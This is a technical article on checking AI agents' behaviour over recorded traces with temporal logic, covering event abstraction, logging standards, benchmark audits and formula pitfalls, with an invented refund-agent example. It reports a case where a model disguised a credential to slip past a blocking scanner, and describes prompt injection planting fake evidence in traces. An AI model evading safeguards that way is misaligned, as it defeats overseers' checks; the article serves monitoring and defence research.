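# Writing and checking behavioural properties of AI agents over recorded traces

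## What a trace invariant is and what checking one can show

A trace invariant is a condition that must hold at every point of a recorded run of a program, such as "no payment leaves the account before a manager has approved it." Computer scientists have stated such conditions in formal logic since at least the 1970s, at first to prove programs correct from their source code and later also to check programs as they ran. The same method is now used for AI agents, which are language models that act on the outside world by calling software tools. It is harder to apply to agents because the rules they should follow usually exist only as prose, in a policy document or a prompt, and because an agent may keep a rule in one run and break it in the next.

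### Agents, tool calls and traces

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as searching a database, sending an email or refunding an order. The model writes out the tool's name and arguments, the software makes the call, and the result goes into the text that the model reads before it picks its next step. This repeats until the model stops calling tools and gives a final answer. The model changes the outside world only through these calls, which is why Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, look for irreversible harm in them.

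Each tool call leaves an entry in a log. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records a step as the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the run. The trace of a run contains all its log entries and the messages the agent and the user exchanged, in order.

Most evaluations check only the final answer, but a run that broke the rules can still produce a correct one. Elkoussy and Perez show two runs of an agent that answers questions about a body of code, with identical prompts. In the first, the agent searches the code, opens a file, looks for the relevant lines and answers. In the second, it gives the same answer without looking anything up. Their procedure has three rules: a search comes before the answer, the agent opens a file, and every name in the answer appears in some tool result. The first run follows all three rules and the second breaks them all, but a test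 of the answer alone gives both full marks. The shortcut works only while what the model remembers matches the code, and nobody gets a warning when it stops matching. They also mention a clinical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications. Its recommendation may be right for one patient, but without the check it can miss a contraindication in another.

Looking at each call separately does not help much either, because the call may not contain the fact that makes it dangerous. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that a transfer may be dangerous because of where the agent found the payee's name, and a deletion because nobody approved it.

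OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports a real case involving a model built to work on its own for very long stretches. A scanner blocked one of the model's actions because it detected an access credential. To get past the scanner, the model disguised the credential so that it never appeared whole. Each step could pass as acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows the whole run and can halt the session, among other changes, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The post gives no rates and does not present the monitor as a checker of formulas,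 so the case is evidence for watching whole runs but not for any particular way of doing so.

### A refund agent

A small invented example will serve from here on. A shop lets an agent handle refunds under a policy with four clauses:

- **Approval:** a refund above $100 needs a supervisor's approval for that order.
- **Amount:** never refund more than the customer paid.
- **Confirmation:** confirm each refund to the customer.
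- **Pressure:** do not pressure the customer.

One customer writes in about two orders, and the agent does the following:

1. It looks up order A17, for which the customer paid $180.
2. A supervisor's approval comes back for A17, $150.
3. It refunds $150 on A17.
4. It looks up order B22, for which the customer paid $240.
5. It refunds $150 on B22.
6. It sends one email saying that both refunds are done.

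The email is true and the customer has the money, so a test of the outcome finds nothing wrong. Which clauses hold?

Checking for approval is harder than it looks. No supervisor approved anything for B22, but an approval for the same sum appears earlier in the run, so a program that checks only whether some approval came before the refund would let step 5 through. A filter on single calls would not help either. Steps 3 and 5 differ only in the order number, so a limit on the amount would block both refunds, including the approved one, or neither.

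The amount clause seems to hold, because $150 is less than both $180 and $240. The clause's meaning is less clear if the customer comes back next week and the agent refunds another $100 on A17. Each refund would be below the price, but together they would exceed it.

Whoever wrote the policy must decide whether one email confirms "each" of two refunds. Comparing order numbers or amounts can't settle the pressure clause, because it depends on the email's content and wording, which the six lines above leave out.

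### Property, invariant, safety, liveness

A property is a condition that each single trace either satisfies or violates. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define a property as a set of executions, and an execution satisfies the property if it belongs to the set. "The agent looks up A17 at some point" is a property, and the run above satisfies it. "The agent usually asks for approval" is not a property, because no single run can satisfy or violate "usually".

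An invariant is a property that must hold at every position of the trace. For example, the stricter reading of the amount clause requires that, at each of the six steps, the total refunded so far on any order not exceed the price paid for that order. The concept comes from program verification and was already well established when *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) defined it as a condition that holds in every state of every possible execution of a program. A trace records only one execution, and the current entry alone rarely contains enough to decide whether the property holds, so an invariant over a trace may refer to earlier events. Xiao and colleagues handle this by letting each test consult a session state, which holds the events so far, facts carried forward (such as the caller's identity) and running counters.

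A safety property rules out a bad event that nothing later can undo. The approval clause is a safety property if it requires approval beforehand. Once $150 has gone out on B22 without approval, an approval at step 7 would not undo the breach. Formally, Alpern and Schneider call P a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. An invariant whose test looks only at the present and the past is therefore always a safety property, because the run up to the first failed test is such a beginning.

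A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. After step 3 the customer has no confirmation yet, but the agent has not broken the confirmation clause, because the email may still come. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P, so nobody can show from an unfinished run that the agent has violated it. Alpern and Schneider worked with infinite executions, whereas an agent's session ends. Xiao and colleagues treat an unmet obligation as pending while the session is open and as a failure once it closes.

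Many rules combine safety and liveness. Under the rule "A supervisor's approval must arrive, and no refund may go out before it does", a premature refund is a permanent violation, but the approval requirement can still be met until the run ends. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Someone writing rules for an agent can therefore ask which part of each clause a program could refute during a run, while there is still time to intervene, and which part it can judge only afterwards. The pressure clause is entirely a safety property because a threatening sentence can't be unsent, though recognising such a sentence is difficult.

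### Why checking falls back on runs

If the shop used an ordinary program for refunds, nobody would need to watch it for breaches of the approval clause. Suppose that only one line in the program issues refunds, and that this line sits directly behind a test for approval. Anyone can then prove the clause from the code. Pnueli describes a system by its possible states, its initial states and a relation R that holds between a state s and each state s′ that may come next. To prove that a condition p is invariant, one shows two things:

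- p(s) holds for every initial state s;
- if p(s) holds and R(s, s′) holds, then p(s′) holds.

Then p holds, by induction, in every state the program can reach. In the refund program, let p be "every order with a refund above $100 has an approval on file". At the start there are no refunds, so p is true. If nobody deletes approvals, no step can make p false, because the program adds a refund only after the test. The proof covers all possible runs, including those that never take place.

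It is hard to write a useful R for an agent because nobody knows how to work out from a model's billions of weights which calls can never follow a given text. Part of that text will also come from emails and web pages that no one has seen yet. Chance is not the obstacle, since R may allow several next states, and the weights fix how probable each next call is given the text so far. If R for the refund agent excluded only the steps we can show to be impossible, it would let a refund follow almost anything, and the second line of the proof would fail.

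The literature mostly reaches the same conclusion. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) calls formal verification before deployment impractical because the models' internal reasoning is opaque. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, notes that an agent generates its plan stochastically and that the plan may be open-ended. An agent is what Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a black-box system, meaning that no reliable model of it exists and an observer has only its executions to examine.

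*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. Model checking uses a model of the system to check whether all of its runs satisfy the property, while runtime verification checks a single run and needs no model. Checking one run is a much simpler computational problem, because it only requires testing whether a given word belongs to a language, whereas model checking has to show that one language contains another. A program called a monitor reads the run's events in order and reports whether the property holds, fails or is still undecided. It can work offline, on a finished record, or online, during the run.

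In 1977, Pnueli adapted a tense logic, a logic of "always" and "at some later time", to reasoning about programs. Researchers in model checking adopted his logic, and it passed from there to runtime verification, which got its name from a workshop in 2001. In *Runtime Verification of Agent Properties*, Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues applied temporal rules to an older kind of agent, written as a logic program. One of their rules is that the agent must never drop an unachieved goal before its deadline. They argue for checking at run time because any proof about an agent that learns would have to be repeated after each thing it learned, and because nobody can list in advance all the situations it will meet. This argument also applies well to language-model agents, whose traces are logs of text and tool calls. TemporalGuard, a system described in *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods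 for fact-checking, treats a conversation as a trace and checks safety rules about its past. Xiao and colleagues do something similar for tool calls.

### What a passed check shows

Suppose that a monitor reads a finished run of the refund agent and reports that all four clauses hold. That result applies only to that run. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report by a European research network, explains that monitoring gives very precise information about the observed run but limited coverage of everything else the system might do. This limit matters more for agents than for most software, because the same prompt can produce a run with the lookups and a run without them. One violation is enough to prove that the agent can break the rule, but a thousand clean runs do not prove that it cannot. They support a claim about how often violations occur, which needs statistics as well as logic.

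The verdict also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. An agent that refuses every refund request satisfies the whole refund policy, because it never makes an unapproved, excessive or unconfirmed refund. The programming newsletter Computer Things makes the general point that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. To address this, one can either add a clause (every valid request gets its refund) or separately measure whether the agent did its job. Dantas and colleagues take the second approach and count a task as a safe success only if the agent completed it correctly and its trace satisfied the property.

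Finally, the monitor can check only what the trace records. If the supervisor approved B22 by telephone, the trace contains no approval and the monitor raises a false alarm. Kekatos and colleagues found the same problem throughout AgentDojo, a public collection of agent runs, many of them under attack. Its traces contain no approval events, so a rule against risky actions without prior approval flagged every risky action. The opposite error, passing a run that broke the rule, is worse. An attacker who can get a line of text into the trace can sometimes supply the evidence a check looks for. In the researchers' tests, a single planted line defeated a naive check on where a payee's details came from. Step 2 of the refund run reads "approval granted for A17". Its value as evidence depends on whether the entry came from the supervisor's system or from a message that anyone could have written.

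## Recording the run and reducing it to events

A monitor's only input is a log of the run. The software around the agent writes this log, and another program cuts it down to the fields that the properties mention before the monitor reads it. Either step can lose a fact that a property depends on, and no formula can recover it. So the first task is to decide what the log records and how its entries become events.

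### From log entry to truth values

Step 5 of the refund run, the refund on order B22, might appear in the shop's log like this:

```
{"time": "14:02:31", "call_id": "c5", "tool": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "B22", "amount": "150.00", "reason": "damaged"},
 "result": {"status": "ok", "refund_id": "R-9931"}, "latency_ms": 412}
```

The refund policy doesn't mention the latency or the refund number. The amount is stored as text, so a program can't compare it with the number 100. The abstraction, a fixed mapping from raw entries to events, turns this entry into refund(order = B22, amount = 150) at position 5. If the shop also has a tool that issues store credit, whoever writes the mapping must decide whether a credit counts as a refund too, which is a question of policy rather than data cleaning.

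A second step turns events into truth values. Xiao and colleagues define this step formally in their system, ContrAgent. The session state is s = (η, κ, ρ), where η is the event history (model inputs and outputs as well as tool calls and results), κ is the context map of facts carried forward, and ρ is the set of session counters.

A deterministic function π maps the history η to an action trace, τ = π(η) = a₁…aₖ, with one record for each agent action. When a tool's result arrives, it fills in a field of the call's record and adds no position to the trace. A user message updates the context map and also adds no position.

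A predicate P(s, a, c) takes the state, the current action record and a fixed parameter, and returns true or false. *Structural* predicates test discrete conditions. Call(T) is true if the agent calls tool T, ArgHas(T, f, p) if argument f of that call matches a text pattern p, OutHas(T, p) if the call's result matches p, and Match(f, k) if field f equals the value stored in the context map under key k. *Numeric* predicates have the form θ(s, a) ⋈ c, where θ extracts a quantity from the state and the action, ⋈ is a comparison such as ≤, and c is a constant. The quantity can be the number of calls to a tool so far, an amount in an argument, or the time since an earlier event. Evaluating predicates doesn't involve a language model, so the same record always gives the same values.

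Suppose the refund agent obtained its approval by calling a tool, so that all six steps are actions. When the approval arrives, the context map stores A17 under the key "approved order". The lookups store the prices, and one counter per order adds up the refunds. Four predicates then cover the approval and amount clauses:

| Position | Action | Refund call | Refund above $100 | Order matches approved order | Refunds exceed price |
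|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up A17 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | request approval, A17 | false | false | false | false |
| 3 | refund $150, A17 | true | true | true | false |
| 4 | look up B22 | false | false | false | false |
| 5 | refund $150, B22 | true | true | false | false |
| 6 | send email | false | false | false | false |

The two refunds differ only in the approval column, which shows the violation. The other four rows are identical, so a formula over these predicates cannot distinguish a lookup from an email. The confirmation clause would need at least one more predicate, such as that the email's text contains "B22".

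Storing approvals under a single key also has a weakness that the table doesn't show. If the supervisor later approved B22 as well, B22 would overwrite A17, and a further approved refund on A17 would look unapproved. The author needs one key per order, or a property that matches approvals to refunds by order number.

The log may also lack a value that a rule needs. If the agent refunds an order that it never looked up, for example, there is no price to compare with the refund. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) treats a predicate over a missing value as false. Under that convention, a rule that forbids "refunds exceed the price" allows the refund, because the predicate is false. A rule that requires "refunds are within the price" at every refund call stops it for the same reason. The two rules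 are equivalent when no value is missing, but the second wording is safer for a rule that guards money.

### One event or two

ContrAgent merges a tool call and its result into one event, so "next" in a formula means the agent's next action. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues record the call and the result as separate events. Each event has six fields: time, actor, kind, tool, arguments and a set of labels. The kind is a tool call, a tool result, an observation or a user message.

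For most rules either choice works, but the choice matters when the agent doesn't wait for a result before acting. Suppose it requests approval for A17, issues the refund immediately, and the approval arrives a second later. In a log of merged records, the approval is at position 2 and the refund at position 3, so a program replaying the finished log reads the approval first and reports no violation. With separate events, the order is request, refund, approval. ContrAgent handles this case during a run because the result field stays empty until the tool returns, and its history η keeps the original order. That order can't be recovered from a log that stores only the merged records, with no time for the result.

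When a call and its result are recorded as separate events, they need a shared identifier to pair them. Some rules depend on this pairing, such as one that accepts a payee's account number only if a lookup returned it.

A single call can also make several facts true. In the military planning scenario of Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, one call may give a casualty record a new location and open a channel to another organisation. They require all these facts to share one time point. If every call produced three facts and the monitor processed them one by one, an approval two calls old would look six steps old, and a rule that accepts approvals up to five steps old would reject it, with no crash or warning to reveal the mistake.

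Deleting events has a similar effect. Kekatos and colleagues replay STAC, a set of 483 recorded attack chains in which harmless-looking calls lead up to a harmful one. In chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a confirmation tool and deletes something. The abstraction drops the search and the read, leaving two events, an approval and a destructive action. This is sound for the rule "an approval came at some earlier time", which doesn't depend on how many events lie in between, but it would be unsound for "an approval came two steps earlier". For rules with time limits, the researchers keep the events' clock times instead of numbering the events.

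### Which arguments to keep

The abstraction of chain 395 also drops the arguments, so a confirmation for one item counts as permission to delete any other item in the chain, which repeats the B22 mistake. The abstraction should keep any argument that a clause compares with something else, such as the order number and amount of a refund, or the text of the confirmation email.

The recorded banking tasks in AgentDojo, run with GPT-4o in 2024, give a rough idea of how keeping one argument in an event changes what a rule flags. If events record only the type of action, a rule has to flag every transfer. When Kekatos and colleagues also kept the payee and flagged only transfers to payees not seen before, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

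The raw log can record more detail than the events, privacy permitting. Anyone can rerun a corrected abstraction over an old log, but only on the fields that the log kept.

### Grouping tools into classes

A rule such as "no destructive action without approval" needs a list of the tools that count as destructive. Kekatos and colleagues use five classes: destructive actions, removal of a protection, payments, data export, and changes to devices or settings. They assign a tool to a class if its name contains a listed word fragment, such as "delete" or "purge".

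To test the method, they labelled 54 tool names by hand, without looking at how the labels would affect detection. The keywords produced 30 class labels, of which 27 were right, a precision of 0.90. Labelling by hand produced 32, so recall was 0.84. The method classified 47 of the 54 tools exactly right and did worst on export, where it missed two of six tools.

An average of this kind is a poor guide to how much damage a single error can do. The fragment "ack", meant to match tools that acknowledge something, also matches the word "slack", so the tools for inviting a user to Slack and removing one both counted as approvals. These two tools accounted for 595 calls, and each call suppressed every later rule in its run. The fragment "transaction" caused the opposite kind of error by matching a tool that only lists recent transactions, so reading a bank statement counted as moving money. Correcting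 these errors raised the share of successful attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

The researchers then reran the check with the same rules but different mappings. On AgentDojo, when they dropped every tool that fell into more than one class, the check flagged 69.0% of successful attacks and 26.0% of harmless runs. When they gave the 54 tools their hand labels, it flagged 79.9% and 43.9%. On STAC, detection ranged from 61.7% to 73.1%. Changing only the mapping therefore moved detection on AgentDojo by 11 points and false alarms by 18. The more accurate labels produced more false alarms because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so each harmless payment or email newly labelled as risky sets off another alarm.

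Anyone running a single agent can avoid most of this, since a team can classify a dozen tools by hand. Keywords are only necessary for a study that covers many toolsets at once. Xiao and colleagues show that little error is left when predicates test for exact tool names and success flags. They examined 5,435 rule-breaking traces from 23 models of 2024 and 2025 on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures. Replacing the most influential predicate with its true value raised the share of violations caught only from 75.1% to 75.4%. The remaining violations were missed because no rule covered them.

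Hand-written classes don't help with a general tool such as a command line, which can list a directory or wipe it. The class of each call depends on its arguments, so the mapping has to inspect the command.

### Whether to include the model's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and a log can store that text. Xiao and colleagues leave it out of the action trace because only tool calls affect the outside world. The monitors of Kekatos and colleagues do not read it either.

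It also matters which component writes the record. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues place their event mapping between the model and the software that executes the tools, so the events stay accurate even if an attacker diverts the agent. This works only if the agent can't tamper with the log, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ContrAgent relies on the surrounding framework to report events faithfully. Reasoning text comes from the model under suspicion, and nobody can yet guarantee that it matches what produced the next call, so a sentence about checking the approval is no evidence that the agent checked it.

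Reasoning text probably belongs in the raw log, where it can help explain a violation that the tool calls have already established. An alarming sentence is a good reason to look closer, but a checker should never mark a property as true because of a reassuring one.

### What logging conventions record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its conventions for generative AI are probably the nearest thing to a common log format for agents. The basic record is a span, which describes one operation and includes its start and end times. The April 2026 version of *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the names of the operation and the model's provider. It also calls for the agent's name, identifier and version, and a conversation identifier, where these are available, and it recommends token counts.

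The conventions make recording messages, system instructions and tool definitions opt-in. They warn that messages are likely to contain personal data, and they advise against recording tool definitions by default because these can be large. A log kept with the default settings could therefore include the refund agent's running time and token use but nothing it wrote to the customer, so nobody could use the log to check the pressure clause.

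OpenTelemetry defines attributes for a tool call's arguments and identifier. In the recorded message history, the call and its response are separate parts that both carry the identifier, so an abstraction can pair them or keep them separate. The conventions for agent spans list no attribute for an approval, for the state of the data before and after a call, or for how much to trust a source, so a team that needs these must add its own attributes.

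The format is also still changing. OpenTelemetry marks these conventions as "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One release added details of tool calls, and another required the tool's name in the span name. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep emitting the old format by default, so logs in both formats will exist. An abstraction that looks for a field under its old name will not find it in newer logs, and its predicates will silently evaluate to false under the convention for missing values. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository, according to its notice *Moved*.

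### What the public benchmarks carry

Researchers mostly test monitors on recorded runs from public benchmarks, so the contents of those runs limit which properties they can evaluate. Kekatos and colleagues audited three collections: 6,899 AgentDojo runs, the 483 STAC chains, and R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agent behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of runs or records in which each field is present.

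| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Clock time | none | none | none |
| Structured state | none | none | none |
| Whether the action is reversible | none | none | none |

AgentDojo's set-up rules out approvals, so better parsing wouldn't find any. The extraction looked for approvals in the names of tools, and the researchers went back to the users' messages to check whether it had missed some. Each run has exactly one user message, which states the task. The agent then carries out the task alone, and the user has no later turn in which to approve anything. None of the benchmark's 68 tools grants approval either.

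STAC averages 2.61 user turns per chain, so users can give approval during a chain. A loose search of the users' text raised the number of chains counted as containing an approval from 6 to 70, and a stricter search for words granting permission found 39. The permission came before the harmful step, and so could have authorised it, in only 3 chains. The attacks work by reaching that step without going back to the user.

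The control was the same count on 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes any data. Those runs average 7.08 user turns. Again no tool grants approvals, but in 1,039 runs (52.5%) the user gives permission in words before the change, always in reply to a message in which the agent called no tool. The rate was higher for GPT-4o (58.0% on airline tasks and 65.4% on retail) than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.5% and 47.4%).

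So approvals are scarce in collections of attacks, but not in agent traces generally. The control doesn't measure how often agents skipped the confirmation. About 89% of the runs include a change to the data, and roughly four in ten of those have no detected permission. Some of those agents may have broken the policy, and some users may have agreed in words the search didn't cover. τ-bench can't replace the other collections, because it contains no labelled attacks. The researchers would like a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

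They also propose a schema of twelve fields for each event:

- **When and who:** timestamp, actor, session identifier
- **What:** tool, action, object, recipient
- **On what authority:** source, approval identifier, trust domain
- **With what effect:** state before, state after

The existing benchmarks supply the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. They have no clock times, approval identifiers, session identifiers, states or trust domains.

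In the refund run, an approval identifier on each refund would make the fault at step 5 obvious, because the B22 refund would have either no identifier or the one issued for A17. The trust domain would show where the approval at step 2 came from.

Kekatos and colleagues say the fields are easy to record because the software around the agent already has all of them at the time of each call. That seems right for times and identifiers, but it is less convincing for the two state fields, which require reading the affected data before and after each call, and for the trust domain, which somebody must first define for every source. The researchers add that a column for approvals stays empty if the interaction provides no way to give approval.

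### Several agents at once

When several agents work in parallel, each agent's events form a separate list, so the earlier assumption that the run is one list no longer holds. A message links two lists, because one agent must send it before another can receive it. Event e comes before event f if a chain of steps leads from e to f, where each step goes to a later event in the same list or from sending a message to receiving it. If no chain connects two events, neither comes first, so the events form a partial order. Merging the lists into a single log puts the unconnected events in an order too, usually by clock time. Whether a property holds may then depend on an order that made no difference to any agent.

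*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from code review. A TestRunner agent tests a patch, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer agent decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the TestRunner reports this to the Committer. A later test fails, and the TestRunner sends a second report, but the Committer decides to merge before it arrives.

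In a log ordered by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, and a monitor reading that log would block the merge. But the Committer could not have known of the failure. Bollig's logic evaluates the rule on what had reached the Committer when it decided. For an event e and an agent B, the latest visible event of B is

last_B(e) = max { f ∈ E_B | f ≤ e },

where E_B is the set of B's events and ≤ is the causal order. The formula @B(φ) is true at e if φ is true at that event, and false if no event of B is visible yet. The term @B.x reads the value of variable x there. Two operators look back along a single agent's own history: Y φ means that φ held at its previous event, and φ₁ S φ₂ ("φ₁ since φ₂") means that φ₂ held at some point and φ₁ has held at every event after it. The Committer's condition on the tests is

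@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed),

together with @TestRunner.candidate = candidate, which ensures that the test result concerns the patch now up for merging. The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" whenever it starts on a new patch, so a pass for an earlier patch no longer counts. In the example both conditions hold and the merge goes ahead.

That verdict is right if the question is whether the Committer followed its rule. But a faulty patch still entered the code, and preventing that requires a different workflow, such as one in which the Committer waits until the TestRunner reports that it has finished. Causal Past Logic checks whether a decision was justified by the information available. The merged log is a better place to look for harm that no single agent could have foreseen.

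To evaluate these formulas during a run, each agent keeps a vector clock, which lists how many of each agent's events are visible to it. It also stores the truth values that the formulas had at each agent's latest visible event. Every message carries a copy of both. The receiving agent compares the message's clock with its own and, for each agent whose count is higher in the message, copies that count and the stored truth values. It then adds one to the count of its own events. An old message that arrives late can't overwrite newer information, because its counts are no higher. Bollig proves that the truth values computed this way match the formulas' definitions, and has checked the core of the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

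The overhead is small for small groups of agents. Checking the code-review condition took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, not counting the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Message size grows with the number of agents. In a test with 16 simple conditions, it rose from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

Operators are easy to misplace. Bollig asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running as a coding agent, three times to write a condition of this kind from a short description. In one attempt it placed "since" outside the @ operator, so the formula covered the history of the deciding agent instead of the agent that had recorded the status. Tests that the coding agent had written exposed the error, and all three final versions were correct.

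Checking such a property after the run requires a log with more information than a single agent's trace needs. The log must record each event's agent and its position in that agent's sequence, and link each received message to the event that sent it. Clock times from different machines can't replace these links because they don't show which reports had arrived when the Committer decided.

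## Writing the property as a formula

After the abstraction, the refund run is a table of truth values with one row per event. A formula combines those values, within and across rows, into one verdict on the run. Dantas and colleagues report that temporal logic is now the dominant language for such formulas in work on verifying agents. Most rules need only a handful of its operators, but small differences between formulas can reverse a verdict, and a few of the published examples contain such mistakes.

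### Looking ahead and looking back

Linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, joins predicates with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators that look ahead from the current event. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) gives the definitions of the two basic ones. For a trace with events 1 to n:

- **X φ ("next φ")** is true at event i if i < n and φ is true at event i + 1.
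- **φ U ψ ("φ until ψ")** is true at event i if ψ is true at some event j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every event from i up to but not including j.

The other operators abbreviate combinations of these:

- **F φ ("eventually φ")** stands for true U φ: φ is true now or later in the run.
- **G φ ("always φ")** stands for ¬F¬φ: φ is true now and at every later event.
- **φ W ψ ("φ weak-until ψ")** stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ: φ holds until ψ arrives, but ψ need not arrive.

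A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at event 1.

At the last event of a trace, the strong next, X φ, is false whatever φ is, because no event follows. An author who wants the formula to be true there uses the weak next, ¬X¬φ. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics for the proof assistant Lean, gives the two operators separate symbols. In *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), a plain X means the weak next, while Elkoussy and Perez use it for the strong one. Copying a formula unchanged from one tool to another can therefore change its verdict.

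An example from Dantas and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They write "check the output immediately after every tool call" as G(tool_call → X verify_output). If the check is itself a tool call, it needs its own check, and so on. An infinite run could go on checking forever, but a finite run has a last call, where the strong X is false, so no finite run with a tool call can satisfy the rule. With the weak next, a finite run with a tool call satisfies the rule only if every step after the first call is a check. Whoever writes the property has to exclude checks from "tool_call".

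A formula from a textbook on infinite runs can mean something different on a recorded trace, which is finite. For example, on an infinite run G F email means that there are infinitely many emails, but on a finite run it is true exactly when the last event is an email.

A second family of operators looks back. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) adds them to LTLf, together with constants that mark the start and end of the trace. Y and S work as in Causal Past Logic, but over the whole trace instead of one agent's events:

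- **Y φ ("yesterday φ")** is true if φ was true at the previous event.
- **O φ ("once φ")** is true if φ is true at the current event or was true at an earlier one.
- **φ S ψ ("φ since ψ")** is true if ψ is or was true at some event and φ has been true at every event after it.

Kekatos and colleagues use "since" (S) in a rule for a smart building, where an agent may set a temperature above 28 only in maintenance mode. They write the condition of being in maintenance mode as ¬maintenance_off S maintenance_on, which means that somebody switched the mode on and nobody has switched it off since.

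Past operators don't let LTLf express anything new, but they often match the wording of a rule more closely. "No refund before an approval" can look forward or back:

¬refund W approval

G(refund → O approval)

The same traces satisfy both versions. In the second, the part inside G is false at the offending refund, which shows where the run went wrong. The second version is also easier to extend, because the author can add conditions on the kind of approval that came earlier.

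### The recurring forms

Few people write these formulas from scratch. For *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected 555 specifications and found that 511 fitted a small set of patterns. Response ("whenever this happens, that follows") accounted for 245, universality ("this always holds") for 119, absence for 85 and precedence for 26. Each pattern also has a scope, such as the whole run, the part after some event, or the part between two events. Of the 511, 438 covered the whole run.

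An older classification sorted properties by the structure of their formulas. *Specification Checking*, a set of lecture slides, argues for sorting them by meaning instead, because engineers should not have to start by reasoning about how a formula is built. DECLARE, which Pesic and colleagues published in 2007, offers a similar catalogue for business processes and defines each form in LTLf. Elkoussy and Perez say that DECLARE directly motivated their own language for agents.

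Seven forms cover most of the rules in the agent literature:

| Form | Formula | Rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | G ¬delete_log | The agent never deletes the audit log. |
| Precedence | G(refund → O policy_check) | A policy check comes before any refund. |
| Response | G(search → F cite) | Every search leads to a citation. |
| Count limit | G(count(transfer) ≤ 2) | The agent makes at most two transfers. |
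| Numeric bound | G(refund → amount ≤ 42) | No refund exceeds $42. |
| Parametric link | G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)) | Money goes only to payees already in the account records. |
| Time window | G ∀o (export(o) → O[0,24] consent(o)) | An export needs consent from the past 24 hours. |

Absence, precedence, response and count limits have counterparts in both Dwyer's patterns and DECLARE. The other three need numbers, data or clocks. Precedence was rare in the 1999 collection, but all five general-purpose rules that Kekatos and colleagues wrote for agents are precedence rules, which require an approval before a risky action.

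An absence property often applies only within a scope, which is a part of the trace. For example, Xiao and colleagues give the rule that nobody may modify a file after an anti-money-laundering check, G(check → G ¬modify). If the agent must make no payments between "pause" and "resume", whoever writes the formula must decide whether a payment in the same event as "resume" breaks the rule. *Property Specification Pattern Notes*, a companion to the patterns, gives different formulas for scopes that include or exclude the events at their edges.

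A formula's meaning also depends on whether its predicates describe events or lasting states. *Events in Property Patterns* (Chechik and Păun, 1999) extends Dwyer's patterns to events, which it treats as changes in a variable's value. Dantas and colleagues forbid access without authentication by writing G(¬auth → ¬access), with no past operator. This works if "auth" stays true while the user is logged in. If "auth" is true only at the login event, the formula forbids every later access, and the person writing it needs "since" to refer back to the login.

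The patterns do not prevent all mistakes. Xiao and colleagues describe a rule against prompt injection as "Send needs reconfirm after untrusted read", and give a formula equivalent to

¬send W reconfirm

The untrusted read does not appear in it. The formula forbids a send in a run that has read nothing suspicious, and after a single reconfirmation it permits every later send, whatever the agent reads in between. A formula closer to the description is

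G(send → ¬(¬reconfirm S untrusted_read))

This formula forbids the agent from sending if it has read something untrusted and has not reconfirmed since. The researchers tested their version on a minimal violating trace and a compliant control, and it gave the expected verdict on both. The two formulas give different verdicts only on other kinds of traces.

### The refund policy

A first attempt at the approval clause uses precedence:

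G(refund_above_100 → O approval)

The $150 refund on A17 at step 3 comes after an approval at step 2, so the condition holds. The refund on B22 at step 5 also comes after that approval, so the condition holds again and the run passes.

The "Before" predicate of Elkoussy and Perez has the same flaw, because it compares only the first approval with the first refund. They also define a predicate that compares chosen occurrences, such as the second approval with the second refund. It would flag step 5, since no second approval exists, but it would also flag a second refund of $20, which needs no approval.

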